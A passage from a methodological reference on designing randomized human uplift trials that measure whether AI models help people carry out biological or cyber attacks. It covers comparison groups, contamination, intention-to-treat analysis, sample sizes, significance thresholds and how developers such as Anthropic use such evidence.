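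Several researchers told Paskov and colleagues that measuring parts of a complex task preserves useful information when few people finish it. The parts need to be well spaced. Most of the milestones in the Active Site trial came late, so Hong and colleagues could not use them to tell people who had made good early progress from those who had barely begun. The AI group's lead showed more clearly in the smaller steps they tracked.

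Progress on early steps may not lead to success. If AI helps people order the right supplies but nobody can do the final step, the average participant gets further but the risk is unchanged. The best partial measures are therefore steps where people usually fail, and whose completion makes success at the whole task much more likely.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a task into independent segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. This shows where people get stuck. It also keeps small mistakes from accumulating across segments, because each segment starts with good materials.

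Researchers cannot work out the success rate for a whole task by multiplying the rates for its segments. If 40 per cent of people complete each of three segments, multiplication gives 6.4 per cent, but the real figure could be anywhere from zero, if nobody completes all three, to 40 per cent, if the same people succeed every time. The Active Site results suggest that people who succeed at one segment are more likely to succeed at another. In the comparison group, five people managed both cloning and virus production, whereas fewer than two would have been expected to if the two outcomes were unrelated. Multiplying the rates would have hidden this small number of unusually capable people, who may be the main concern in a misuse study.

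A study should normally keep the whole workflow as its primary outcome if the decision depends on whether people can complete it. Researchers can choose a few partial measures in advance to show whether AI is moving people closer to completion. If a pilot suggests that almost nobody will finish, they should give participants more time or choose an intermediate step as the primary outcome, and accept the lower PRECIS-2 score.

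### What safety rules out

Researchers cannot test some realistic outcomes, because they cannot let participants produce a dangerous agent, seek out illegal suppliers or rehearse an attack on real people. Romero-Severson and colleagues would also reject a task whose materials are harmless separately but hazardous together, even if the correct method never combines them, because a novice might combine them by mistake. They recommend a formal ethics review even where the law does not require one, and warn against paying participants so much that they feel unable to refuse.

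These rules limit what a laboratory study can show about an attack. The Active Site trial kept its tasks separate for safety and left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. If AI helps most with the missing parts, a trial like this will understate the uplift. If those parts remain the main obstacle, a large uplift in the laboratory could overstate the risk. Researchers can cover some of the missing parts with written tasks, but the results then depend on graders' opinions.

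### The routes a study leaves out

A researcher running a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that one of the team's biggest worries was whether its practice networks resembled real ones: "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Even a realistic task usually covers only one way of causing harm. Another researcher pointed out that they can't study anything without restricting the possible routes, so a finding of no uplift applies only to the route they tested.

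Attackers can choose their route, so a study that tests only one may underestimate the risk. Suppose AI makes only one of ten routes much easier. Researchers who test one route at random will miss it nine times out of ten, while an attacker who compares the routes may find it. Something similar happened in the RAND study, where teams could choose their own methods. One team with LLM A avoided some of the harder biological work and concentrated on the rest of its plan. It earned the highest viability score of the original twelve teams, although its scenario was also the easiest biologically.

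Open-ended tasks allow this kind of choice, but they make plans harder to compare because teams solve different problems. Paskov and colleagues consider a narrower task defensible if researchers state its limits clearly and match it to their research question. Researchers can also study a step that many routes share. The result is relevant to every route that depends on that step, although an attacker may find a route that avoids it.

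## The comparison group and who is counted

Uplift is a difference between two groups, so researchers can change it without changing the AI system. Giving the comparison group better resources reduces uplift, as does counting people who ignored the rules. PRECIS-2 has no domain for the comparison group, so researchers have to justify their choice of comparison group themselves.

### What the comparison group may use

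Studies vary widely in what they let the comparison group use. Some of the researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed limit the group to basic internet search or other tools without AI, while others let it consult human experts or use alternative software. In the invented example below, 26 per cent of people succeed with a new model, and the uplift depends entirely on what the comparison group can use.

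| Comparison group's resources | Success rate | Uplift from the new model | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet without AI features | 10% | 16 points | What does the model add to the resources people had before AI? |
| Ordinary internet, with AI summaries in search results | 14% | 12 points | What does it add to the resources anyone has today? |
| Internet and an open-weight model | 22% | 4 points | What does it add to the AI that people can already download? |
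| Internet and a human adviser | 30% | −4 points | Can it replace a knowledgeable person? |

An older commercial model could replace the open-weight one but would be a less stable reference. Its developer can withdraw it or strengthen its safeguards, whereas nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. With either comparison, the baseline includes the risk from existing AI. Researchers should report each group's success rate as well as the difference, because a 4-point uplift can't show whether a baseline of 22 per cent was already too high.

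A trial can also include two comparison groups, one with an earlier model and one with only the internet, as Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview did. The internet-only group makes the "boiling frog" problem easier to spot, because small gains over each previous model would add up to a growing gap over the same internet-only baseline.

Human advice is harder to standardize, because a virologist and a school biology teacher would set very different standards for the AI system to beat. If one adviser serves ten participants, all ten may repeat the adviser's mistakes, and the study contains less independent information than its size suggests. Researchers also have to decide whether the AI group gets human advice too. Trained biologists can consult colleagues whether or not they have AI, so a pragmatic study of them would let both groups do so and measure what AI adds.

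Some interviewees wanted the field to agree on standard sets of comparison resources for common settings, such as academic research. Standard sets would make studies easier to compare, but could discourage researchers from choosing resources that fit their threat model.

### The internet without AI

Active Site gave its comparison group an AI-free internet. Hong and colleagues describe firewalls on the network and on each device that blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the summaries that search engines place above their results. An ordinary person searching the web in mid-2025 would have seen those summaries, so the AI-free internet was an explanatory choice. It made the contrast between the groups sharper than it would be outside the study.

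Using a comparison group without AI becomes a more explanatory choice every year as developers build AI into search engines, word processors and laboratory software. It also becomes harder to carry out. A firewall can block a chatbot, but it cannot remove all the web pages that people have written with one. It is also unclear what counts as AI, as one interviewee pointed out to Paskov and colleagues, since programmers had code-completion software long before they had AI assistants.

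An AI-free comparison is still the best way to measure how much AI as a whole has changed what people can do, but it has a weakness that will probably grow. People who are used to asking a chatbot may get worse at searching without one. If so, a comparison group in 2027 could do worse than similar people did before chatbots existed, and the study would overstate what AI has added.

### Contamination and spillover

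What counts as contamination depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. Reading an AI summary breaks the rules if the group is limited to an AI-free internet, but not if it has the ordinary internet. Paskov and colleagues distinguish contamination from spillover, which also makes the groups more alike but happens indirectly, for example when a participant passes on a chatbot's advice to someone in the comparison group over lunch.

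Medical researchers have the same problem when a treatment consists of advice or training. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* covers 234 articles on trials in mental health. Typically, about one in eight people in the comparison group received the treatment being tested. If one in eight people in the comparison group of an uplift study used AI, and everyone in the AI group did, the measured uplift would shrink by an eighth. The study would then need about 31 per cent more people (1 ÷ 0.875²) to detect it.

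The most common precautions in those trials included keeping the groups apart in space or time and randomizing whole clinics instead of individuals. Active Site kept its two groups in separate rooms. An uplift study could randomize whole classes or laboratories, but people in the same class tend to resemble one another, which reduces the information each of them adds. The required sample grows by a factor of

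1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of people in each class and r is the correlation between classmates' results. With 20 people per class and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.95. That is a much higher price than the 31 per cent, although a larger sample makes up only for the lost precision. It does not correct the bias from contamination.

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested restricted laptops, monitoring, and an "amnesty" after the study in which people can admit to using AI without penalty. An amnesty takes little effort and gives researchers a better estimate of contamination. Some interviewees would also remove the people who broke the rules, which is riskier than it sounds.

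### Expectations that nobody can blind

Researchers cannot blind participants, because participants know whether they are using a chatbot. Knowing this makes AI users more confident, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, by Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, describes several other effects. People without AI may become discouraged, or they may work harder to prove that they can manage without it, which reduces the measured uplift. People with AI may try harder because the tool is new or because they think the researchers expect them to do well.

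An explanatory approach treats all effects of participants' expectations as distortion. A pragmatic approach can count them as part of the AI's effect, but only if an attacker would share those expectations. Participants may be disappointed to be assigned to the comparison group, or eager to please the researchers if they are given the AI. Attackers would have neither reaction, because both come from being in a study, so even a pragmatic study should try to prevent them.

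In mental health trials, researchers often tell participants only about the treatment they will receive. Doing the same in an uplift study would keep the comparison group from knowing what the other group received, but it withholds information from volunteers. Kelly and colleagues say that researchers who use deception need an ethics board's approval and should explain the study to participants afterwards. They also recommend giving both groups the same screen layout, with the AI features switched off for the comparison group. This prevents the effect of a better interface from being mistaken for the effect of a better model, but participants can still tell which group they are in.

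Researchers can come closer to blinding by giving people one of two models without saying which. Suppose 10 per cent succeed with the internet alone, 15 per cent with a weak model and 26 per cent with a strong one. Expectations about AI cannot easily explain the 11-point gap between the two models, because both groups have a chatbot and the same reason to trust it. The 5-point gap between the weak model and the internet alone combines the effect of those expectations with any help the model gave. Participants may still guess which model they have from the quality of its answers, so expectations could account for some of the gap between the models.

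### Estimands and the two ways of counting people

An estimand is a precise definition of the effect a trial aims to estimate. It specifies the participants, the two conditions, the outcome, how the conditions are compared, and how dropouts and rule-breaking are handled. Active Site's main estimand was the difference between the groups in the share of participants who completed the core tasks, whether or not they left early or broke the rules. For the time participants took to succeed, the researchers used a hypothetical estimand, which is the effect that would have occurred if nobody had left early or broken the rules.

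The two common ways of counting people estimate different effects. McCoy's *Understanding the Intention-to-treat Principle in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2017) defines an intention-to-treat analysis as one that counts everyone in the group to which they were originally assigned, whatever treatment they received. In an uplift study, this estimates the effect of offering people AI. A per-protocol analysis includes only those who followed the study's rules, and is meant to estimate the effect of using AI as the study intended.

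*Pragmatic Trial Design to Compare Real-world Effectiveness of Different Treatments*, a European consensus statement on trials in bowel disease, recommends intention-to-treat as the primary analysis of a pragmatic trial and allows a per-protocol analysis as a secondary one. It defines the per-protocol effect as the effect researchers would have seen if everyone had followed the protocol. That effect is worth knowing, but counting only the people who did follow the protocol is an unreliable way to estimate it.

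### How dropping rule-breakers undoes randomization

Suppose a study has 100 people in each group, and AI makes no difference to anyone. In each group, 20 people are unusually determined and will use a chatbot whether or not the rules allow it. Half of these determined people succeed, compared with 15 per cent of the rest.

| | Comparison group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Determined people who succeed | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
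| Other people who succeed | 12 of 80 | 12 of 80 |
| Everyone | 22 of 100 (22%) | 22 of 100 (22%) |
| Without the rule-breakers | 12 of 80 (15%) | 22 of 100 (22%) |

An intention-to-treat analysis correctly shows no uplift. A per-protocol analysis drops the 20 determined rule-breakers from the comparison group but keeps the equally determined people in the AI group, so it shows an uplift of 7 points even though the model is useless. Moving the rule-breakers into the AI group would increase this false uplift to about 12 points, because 27 per cent of the people who used AI succeeded (32 of 120), compared with 15 per cent of those who did not. If the rule-breakers were instead the people who struggled most, dropping them would raise the comparison group's success rate and could hide a real uplift.

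The Coronary Drug Project, a large trial of drugs to prevent heart disease, shows that people who follow a trial's instructions can be very different from those who do not. According to *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*, about a third of patients in both the clofibrate group and the placebo group took less than 80 per cent of their medication. Five-year mortality was almost the same, at 20.0 per cent with clofibrate and 20.9 per cent with the placebo. But among patients on the placebo, those who took it as prescribed were much more likely to survive than those who did not. An inert pill is very unlikely to explain that difference, so the patients who took it must have differed from the others in other ways.

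The original analysts could not remove this gap by adjusting for patients' characteristics. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* describes a 2016 reanalysis that cut the gap in five-year survival from 10.9 to 2.5 percentage points by using newer methods. Adjustment can therefore make a per-protocol analysis usable if the researchers have measured the relevant characteristics. An uplift study can record every search and prompt, but it will probably have no good measure of participants' determination.

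Dropping rule-breakers is especially a problem in misuse research, because someone who ignores the rules to get a better tool may resemble an attacker more closely than anyone else in the comparison group.

### The effect among people who comply

Researchers can estimate the effect of using AI without dropping anyone. Take the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when planning their trial, 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Now suppose that a fifth of the comparison group uses AI and a fifth of the AI group does not. If these people are otherwise typical, the success rates become

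comparison group: 0.8 × 18.8 + 0.2 × 40.4 = 23.1%

AI group: 0.8 × 40.4 + 0.2 × 18.8 = 36.1%

The effect of assignment is 12.96 points, or about 13.0, although AI raises the success rate of those who use it by 21.6. The two are related by

effect among compliers = effect of assignment ÷ (share of AI group using AI − share of comparison group using AI)

which here is 12.96 ÷ (0.80 − 0.20) = 21.6. Compliers are people who use AI if the study gives it to them and otherwise do without.

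The formula works because randomization puts roughly equal numbers of each kind of person in both groups. Assignment makes no difference to people who would use AI in either group or to people who would never use it. The whole effect of assignment therefore comes from the compliers, who make up 60 per cent of participants. Dividing that effect by 0.60 gives the average effect on compliers, even if the other two kinds of people are much more or less able than they are.

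*Instrumental variable methods for a binary outcome* sets out three conditions for this method:

- assignment is unrelated to participants' other characteristics, which randomization is meant to ensure;
- assignment changes how many people use the treatment;
- assignment affects the outcome only through use of the treatment.

The formula above also assumes that nobody would use AI only when the rules forbid it, and that one person's assignment doesn't affect another person's result (no spillover).

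The hardest requirement to meet is that assignment affects scores only through AI use. It fails if people in the comparison group are disappointed and stop trying, because their assignment has then lowered their scores without changing their use of AI. It also fails if researchers define "use" badly. *Instrumental Variable Methods to Target Hypothetical Estimands With Longitudinal Repeated Measures Data*, which applies the method to a drug trial, warns that the condition depends heavily on how researchers define adherence. If "use" means ten or more prompts, a participant who solves a problem with three counts as a non-user even though AI helped them.

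Underreporting also biases the result. If only half of the rule-breakers in the example admit to using AI, the researchers will divide by 0.70 and get 18.5 points instead of 21.6. The correction also doesn't make a small study more informative, because it enlarges the margin of error along with the estimate. With 72 people in each group, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −2 to 28 points for the effect of assignment and from about −3 to 46 points for the effect on compliers.

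For a study of an unreleased model, the relevant comparison is between an AI group in which a fifth do not use the model and a comparison group in which nobody does. People who ignore a chatbot they have been offered are part of ordinary use, so the result should include them. But if the developer never released the model, nobody could break the rules to get it. In the example, the effect is 36.1 − 18.8, or about 17.3 points. It lies between the intention-to-treat estimate, which is too low, and the effect among compliers, which is too high. To estimate it from real data, researchers would have to assume that rule-breakers gain as much from AI as compliers do.

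Medical researchers already plan for this kind of correction. *The 4MOTHERS trial of the impact of a mobile money-based intervention* is the protocol for a trial in Madagascar of a scheme that helps women use maternal health care. The main analysis is by intention-to-treat, and a secondary "contamination-adjusted" analysis accounts for women who use the scheme in comparison areas or do not use it where it is offered. Kelly and colleagues also recommend intention-to-treat as the main analysis for AI studies, with the effect among compliers as a check on the result.

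### What switching does to the sample size

A standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, a depends on the significance test and b on the power. For a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, a is 1.645, and for 90 per cent power, b is 1.282. With the planned rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent,

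n = 8.57 × (0.153 + 0.241) ÷ 0.216² ≈ 72

Hong and colleagues reported about 75, which is the result of a common variant of the formula that pools the two success rates. When a fifth of each group switches, the rates become 23.1 and 36.1 per cent, and

n = 8.57 × (0.178 + 0.231) ÷ 0.1296² ≈ 208

The difference between the groups has fallen to 60 per cent of its original size. The sample-size formula divides by the square of this difference, so the study needs nearly three times as many people. If the researchers kept 72 people in each group, their chance of detecting the effect would fall from 90 to about 53 per cent. Active Site largely avoided this problem because few people in its comparison group reported using AI.

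### The guidelines and their stricter threshold

In May 2026, Kelly and colleagues published 33 guidelines meant to help researchers plan studies, help reviewers judge them, and provide a basis for future standards. Each guideline includes practical steps and the reason for it. Among other things, Kelly and colleagues recommend that researchers justify the comparison condition, track who actually uses AI, and say in the abstract whether a study measures efficacy or effectiveness. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines produces better studies.

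Under their most demanding guideline, a new claim that AI has an effect needs a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. They argue that early studies in a young field set precedents, and that researchers have many chances to choose an analysis that happens to give a striking result. When AI has no effect, the stricter threshold reduces the share of studies that wrongly report one from 5 to 0.5 per cent.

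The table applies the formula to the Active Site planning figures. A two-sided test allows for the possibility that AI makes people worse.

| Test | People per group, nobody switches | People per group, a fifth switches |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided, 5% | 72 | 208 |
| Two-sided, 5% | 89 | 255 |
| Two-sided, 0.5% | 141 | 406 |

Those figures assume a large effect. Kelly and colleagues advise researchers who have no earlier results to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size with 90 per cent power at their significance threshold takes roughly 420 to 740 people in total, compared with 110 in the median study in Paskov and colleagues' interviews.

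### False alarms and missed dangers

A stricter significance threshold reduces false positives, but it also makes a study more likely to miss a real effect unless the sample is larger. With 72 people per group and the planned success rates, moving from a one-sided 5 per cent test to a two-sided 0.5 per cent test raises the chance of missing the uplift from 10 to about 45 per cent.

Suppose researchers run 1,000 such studies and the model gives real uplift in 200 of them. The looser test would produce about 40 false alarms and miss 20 real dangers, while the stricter test would produce about 2 false alarms and miss 91. The stricter test therefore avoids 38 false alarms but misses 71 more dangers, which is worthwhile only if a false alarm does nearly twice as much harm as a missed danger. How much harm each error does depends on the decision, but for a model that might help someone cause a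 mass-casualty attack, most people would consider a missed danger more harmful.

However, false alarms can also do harm. Paskov and colleagues note that poorly designed studies can lead to unnecessary restrictions on beneficial uses of AI as well as to false confidence in a model's safety. Repeated false alarms could also teach decision-makers to ignore the next one. Kelly and colleagues do not want readers to discard a result that misses the threshold. They ask researchers to report the exact p-value and the effect size, and to describe the evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong. By that standard, a p-value of 0.03 for dangerous uplift is suggestive evidence. That may be enough to justify precautions, so the threshold is a poor rule for deciding when to worry, though it is a sensible one for deciding what the field has established.

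Kelly and colleagues warn that underestimating AI can lead to complacency and too little investment in safety. They suggest that researchers who expect little or no effect consider equivalence testing, which tests whether the data can rule out an effect large enough to matter. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a model is safe. If 20 per cent of people succeed with or without AI, a study needs about 274 people per group for a 90 per cent chance of ruling out an uplift of 10 percentage points, using a one-sided 5 per cent test.

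Contamination is more dangerous in a study of this kind. Medical researchers like intention-to-treat partly because it rarely exaggerates a treatment's benefit. Feinman (2009), in *Intention-to-treat. What is the question?*, objects that it can also make an effective treatment look worthless, because it mixes the question of whether the treatment works with whether people took it. That error delays a useful medicine in a drug trial, but in an uplift study it makes a dangerous model look safe. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 20 to 30 per cent, but a fifth of each group switches. The measured uplift will average 6 points, and the study with 274 people per group will wrongly rule out a 10-point uplift about 29 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5. Researchers who want to claim that a model adds little should therefore measure contamination carefully and check that the claim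 still holds after correcting for it.

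## Which design suits which decision

A developer about to release a model can't judge whether it is safe from a trial result alone. The developer needs more evidence to conclude that the model is safe if skilled, well-supported people gain nothing from it, or that it is dangerous if they gain a great deal.

### The argument from an idealized trial

Trialists widely accept that a medical treatment probably doesn't work if an explanatory trial finds no effect. Kent and Kitsios (2009), in *Against pragmatism*, list other reasons a trial can find no effect: poor diagnosis, patients who were too ill or skipped their treatment, inexperienced clinics, noisy measurement and too few patients. Explanatory researchers try to remove these causes by testing the treatment under the most favourable conditions, so the likeliest remaining explanation is that the treatment is ineffective. Advocates of pragmatic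 trials agree. Treweek and Zwarenstein (2009), in *Making trials matter*, see no need for more trials once an idealized one has ruled out a benefit in the patients most likely to respond.

For AI, the argument is that an idealized trial sets an upper bound on what an attacker could gain. It has four premises:

- participants used the model at least as well as any target user would;
- the support they received did not shrink the uplift by helping the comparison group too;
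- the measured outcome is necessary to the harm;
- the upper end of the interval for the uplift lies below the level of concern.

Drug trials show that conditions suited to detecting a benefit can make a danger harder to detect. Treweek and Zwarenstein describe the VIGOR trial, which compared the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) with an older one, naproxen. The researchers excluded patients with recent heart trouble and followed the others for eight months on average. Patients on rofecoxib had more heart trouble than those on naproxen, but the prevailing explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. The danger became clear only after a later trial enrolled higher-risk patients and followed them for longer, and the manufacturer then withdrew the drug.

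### Whether participants used the model well enough

Ordinary participants do not meet the premise about skill. In the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, novices often scored below the models they used. Training helps, but subject knowledge matters too. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company's own STEM fellows had to draw on their expertise to ask questions that produced useful answers when they tested the model.

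"Any target user" is also a demanding standard. If none of 50 skilled participants finds a better way to use a model, up to 6 per cent of similar people might still find one (1 − 0.05^(1/50)). After release, one person's discovery can spread to everyone else, so a premise that held during the trial could fail a few months later.

Tests of a model working alone have the same weakness. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's chemical and biological findings, questions a test in which the model had to design RNA sequences. The model could use a million tokens, which cost about $50, while the people it competed with had two to three hours, worth $300 to $750 at the specialist wages the reviewers assume. The reviewers estimate that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, and suspect that a larger budget would have raised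 the model's score.

### Support that shrinks the uplift

The premise about support can fail even in a well-run trial. In a hypothetical example, both groups receive expert coaching on the task as part of their support.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Support | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

Support from coaches helps both groups, but it halves the uplift because the coaches have already taught the comparison group much of what they could have learned from the model. If the developer's threshold for concern were 15 points, a model that gives unsupported people 20 points of uplift would fall below the threshold in the supported trial, where the uplift would be only 10 points.

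Other kinds of support increase the uplift instead. Suppose only one unsupported person in five could get access to a laboratory, and that the 10 and 30 per cent in the table apply to people who have one. Without support, the success rates would be 2 and 6 per cent, an uplift of 4 points. Giving everyone a laboratory raises the uplift to 20 points, because it removes an obstacle that the model could not. Researchers who want an upper bound should therefore provide the support that AI cannot, along with help in using AI, but no advice on the task itself. Randomizing the support would show whether they had chosen the right kinds.

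A weaker form of the argument survives even if support does shrink the uplift. As long as support never makes people worse at the task,

uplift in ordinary use ≤ success rate with AI in ordinary use ≤ success rate with AI and support

In the table, this limits the uplift to 60 points, which is too high a limit to be useful. But if only 2 per cent of people succeeded with both AI and excellent support, people without support could gain at most 2 points from AI. An idealized trial is therefore most reassuring when almost everyone fails even with the model, and much less reassuring when half of each group succeeds.

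### Whether the outcome is necessary

A trial can measure a step that is necessary for an attack but is not the one that stops attackers. Suppose 40 per cent of people can do the laboratory work with or without AI, but AI raises their chance of obtaining materials from 5 to 20 per cent. If the two are independent, the chance of managing both rises from 2 to 8 per cent. A trial of the laboratory work alone would find no uplift, even though the model had quadrupled the chance of success. A null result is reassuring only if nearly everyone fails at the measured outcome, even with AI.

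Many of the outcomes that studies measure are not strictly necessary for an attack. A funded group can hire a technician instead of learning a technique, and an attacker may choose a route that the study left out. Other outcomes may not measure the relevant ability well. Anthropic plans to drop one of its automated DNA-design tests because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work biologically.

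### Whether the interval is low enough

A result that is "not significant" does not satisfy the premise about the interval. In the Active Site trial, the interval for the pooled estimate on a typical laboratory task reached 2.62 times the comparison group's rate, so the trial could not rule out a doubling. For completing all three core tasks, the published counts give an interval from about −10 to +7 percentage points. This excludes an uplift of 15 points, which Righetti's post for METR uses as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. The trial therefore rules out one plausible level of concern but not the other. Developers need to choose the level, and say whether it is a ratio or a difference, before they see any results.

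The trial shows that the model is safe only if all four premises are true, though the model might still be safe if one is false. A reader who is 80 per cent sure of each premise, and regards them as independent, should be only 41 per cent sure that all four are true (0.8⁴).

Righetti thinks it is still unknown whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect. The reason seems to be that giving participants a free laboratory overstates the uplift for someone who has none, while their clumsy use of the model understates it for someone who will learn to use it well. Calling a trial "idealized" does not show which error is larger.

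### From a large uplift to real danger

A large uplift under ideal conditions does not establish a serious danger in the world, because an attacker still faces at least four obstacles: acquiring materials and equipment, concealing the work, getting help from a model with safeguards, and staying motivated through repeated failure.

Suppose a trial finds an uplift of 20 points. Of the people who might attempt an attack, one in ten could acquire what they need, half of those would avoid detection, a quarter of the remainder would get useful help despite the safeguards, and two in five of those would persist. The average uplift is then

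20 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 points

or a two-hundredth of the trial's result. The numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would shrink the uplift considerably.

The reduced figure can also mislead. If one attacker in 200 could overcome all four obstacles and the rest could overcome none, the average gain would still be 0.1 points, but that one attacker would gain the full 20. AI may also make the obstacles easier to overcome. Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic described it as very strong at high-level tasks such as logistics. And a small average can matter when the harm is extreme, since a gain of 0.1 points among 300 would-be attackers means 0.3 extra successes on average.

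Medical researchers have a similar problem with positive results. Treweek and Zwarenstein cite a survey of people with asthma in which a median of 4 per cent of those with current symptoms would have qualified for the major trials behind the international guidelines. Those trials could show that a treatment worked without showing how well it worked for most patients. Similarly, a large uplift measured under idealized conditions is a good reason to prepare safeguards but a poor estimate of how many attacks would succeed.

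### The medical case against pragmatism

Treweek and Zwarenstein argued that more trials should be pragmatic. Replying a month later, Kent and Kitsios accepted that pragmatic trials are useful but disagreed that these trials come closer to a treatment's true effect, because they don't believe a treatment has one. They compared a treatment's effect to weight. A litre of water weighs a little over a third as much on Mars as on Earth, and neither figure is its true weight. A treatment's effect likewise depends on the patient and the circumstances.

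They also think pragmatic trials can mislead whatever their result. If a broad trial finds no effect, the treatment may still work for some patients or in better clinics. If it finds a benefit, doctors may give the treatment to people who have little to gain. Their example is an 85-year-old woman with recent diabetes and heart failure who already takes five medicines. They would not give her another diabetes drug just because she met the entry criteria of a successful trial. They also worry that testing a demanding treatment in poorly resourced clinics gives health services an excuse to do nothing, because it takes usual care as the standard instead of the best care those services could achieve.

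Treweek and Zwarenstein had already answered the point about individual patients by arguing that doctors seldom know which characteristics determine a patient's response, so the average effect in unselected patients is usually the best estimate for any one of them. Thabane, Kaczorowski and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the confusion and controversies around pragmatic trials*, add that critics often judge pragmatic trials by standards meant for explanatory ones. Their example is a trial of blood-pressure checks and health education for older people in 39 Ontario communities. It tested whether a programme run largely by volunteers would make a difference, since nobody doubted that lowering blood pressure prevents illness. The programme cut hospital admissions for heart attack, heart failure and stroke by 9 per cent.

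Thabane and colleagues concede that when a pragmatic trial finds no benefit, nobody can tell whether the treatment is worthless or whether it is good but too few people accepted or used it. Likewise, if novices gain nothing from using a chatbot at home, the model may be harmless, or the novices may not have learned to use it yet. Kent and Kitsios's complaint about usual care also applies, because a study of present habits takes those habits as its standard even though they will probably improve. But an estimate of present risk has to reflect how people use AI now, including how badly they use it.

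The NIH Collaboratory, a US programme that supports pragmatic trials, advises researchers in its guide *Pragmatic Elements* to choose how pragmatic to make each element of a trial according to the question they want to answer. The guide treats neither pragmatic nor explanatory design as inherently better.

### Four decisions and the nine choices

The table applies that advice to four decisions. It uses the adapted scale, which runs from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic). The scores are suggestions made for this reference, measured against the target user's present use of AI.

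| Design choice | Rule out a capability before release | Trigger safeguards | Estimate present risk | Check benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Recruitment | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Setting | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Organisation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Flexibility (delivery) | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Flexibility (adherence) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Follow-up | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Primary outcome | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
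| Primary analysis | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

**To rule out a capability before release**, researchers should make most design choices more explanatory. They should recruit experienced AI users, reward success, supply a good laboratory, switch off safeguards and provide specialist help with the model. They should avoid people who could do the task unaided, since AI has little to add for them. The outcome should still be pragmatic, measuring whether participants complete the whole workflow. Fewer people finish a whole workflow than a single step, so the success rate with AI sets a tighter upper bound on uplift, as long as the workflow contains no step that an attacker could skip. The study also needs enough participants to rule out uplift at the level of concern.

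When the decision is whether to trigger safeguards, speed matters more than certainty, because unnecessary safeguards usually do less harm than missing ones. The outcome and follow-up can therefore be more explanatory. Researchers could give people with partial expertise a few days to complete a difficult intermediate step or write a plan for experts to grade. A suggestive result would be enough to justify safeguards, but a null result from such a short study should not reassure anyone.

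**To estimate present risk**, a study should match the threat model in nearly every design choice. Participants should use the public version of the model, with its safeguards on, as much or as little as they like, and the comparison group should have ordinary internet access. A few scores stay at 4 because researchers have to find stand-ins for attackers and keep the work safe. The study also has to be large because varied participants dilute an effect, as *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* points out.

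**Checking benchmarks.** To learn whether benchmark scores predict human performance, researchers should randomly assign similar people to several fixed models and see whether success rises with the models' scores. They should strictly control how the models are delivered and measure success on practical work. The models' scores also need to differ widely. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Anthropic reports scores of 0.59 for Mythos 5, 0.58 for Mythos 5.1 and 0.55 for Claude Opus 5, all far above the experts' average of 0.221. On an older version of the test, the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 was reversed, with scores of 0.59 and 0.56. Researchers would learn little about the benchmark from a trial of these three models alone, so they should include some much weaker ones.

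The primary analysis is the only design choice that is the same for every decision, although a study meant to rule out danger must also correct for contamination.

### How Anthropic uses uplift evidence

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven leading developers to have reported such a trial as of July 2025. The count must exclude older models, since OpenAI had published its GPT-4 study 18 months earlier. Anthropic's practice is therefore the best documented, though other developers may use uplift evidence differently.

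Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4 using several tests, including a trial in which participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. In its *System card* (2025), Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out uplift at the level its policy called ASL-3, and it released the model with the matching safeguards. It is right to act without proof of danger, as Anthropic did, when the decision is whether to trigger safeguards.

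By 2026, Anthropic found it hard to draw firm conclusions about biological risk. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls biology a "zone of ambiguity". The company's models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it finished.

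In the September 2026 system card, Anthropic lists uplift trials as one kind of evidence, alongside automated tests, expert red-teaming and outside assessments. It may skip the trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because it considers them unlikely to change the assessment. It may also spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place. This has happened with CB-1, the threshold for known weapons. Anthropic applies the CB-1 safeguards to Mythos 5.1 as a precaution, as it did to Mythos 5. It judged, with some uncertainty, that its less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

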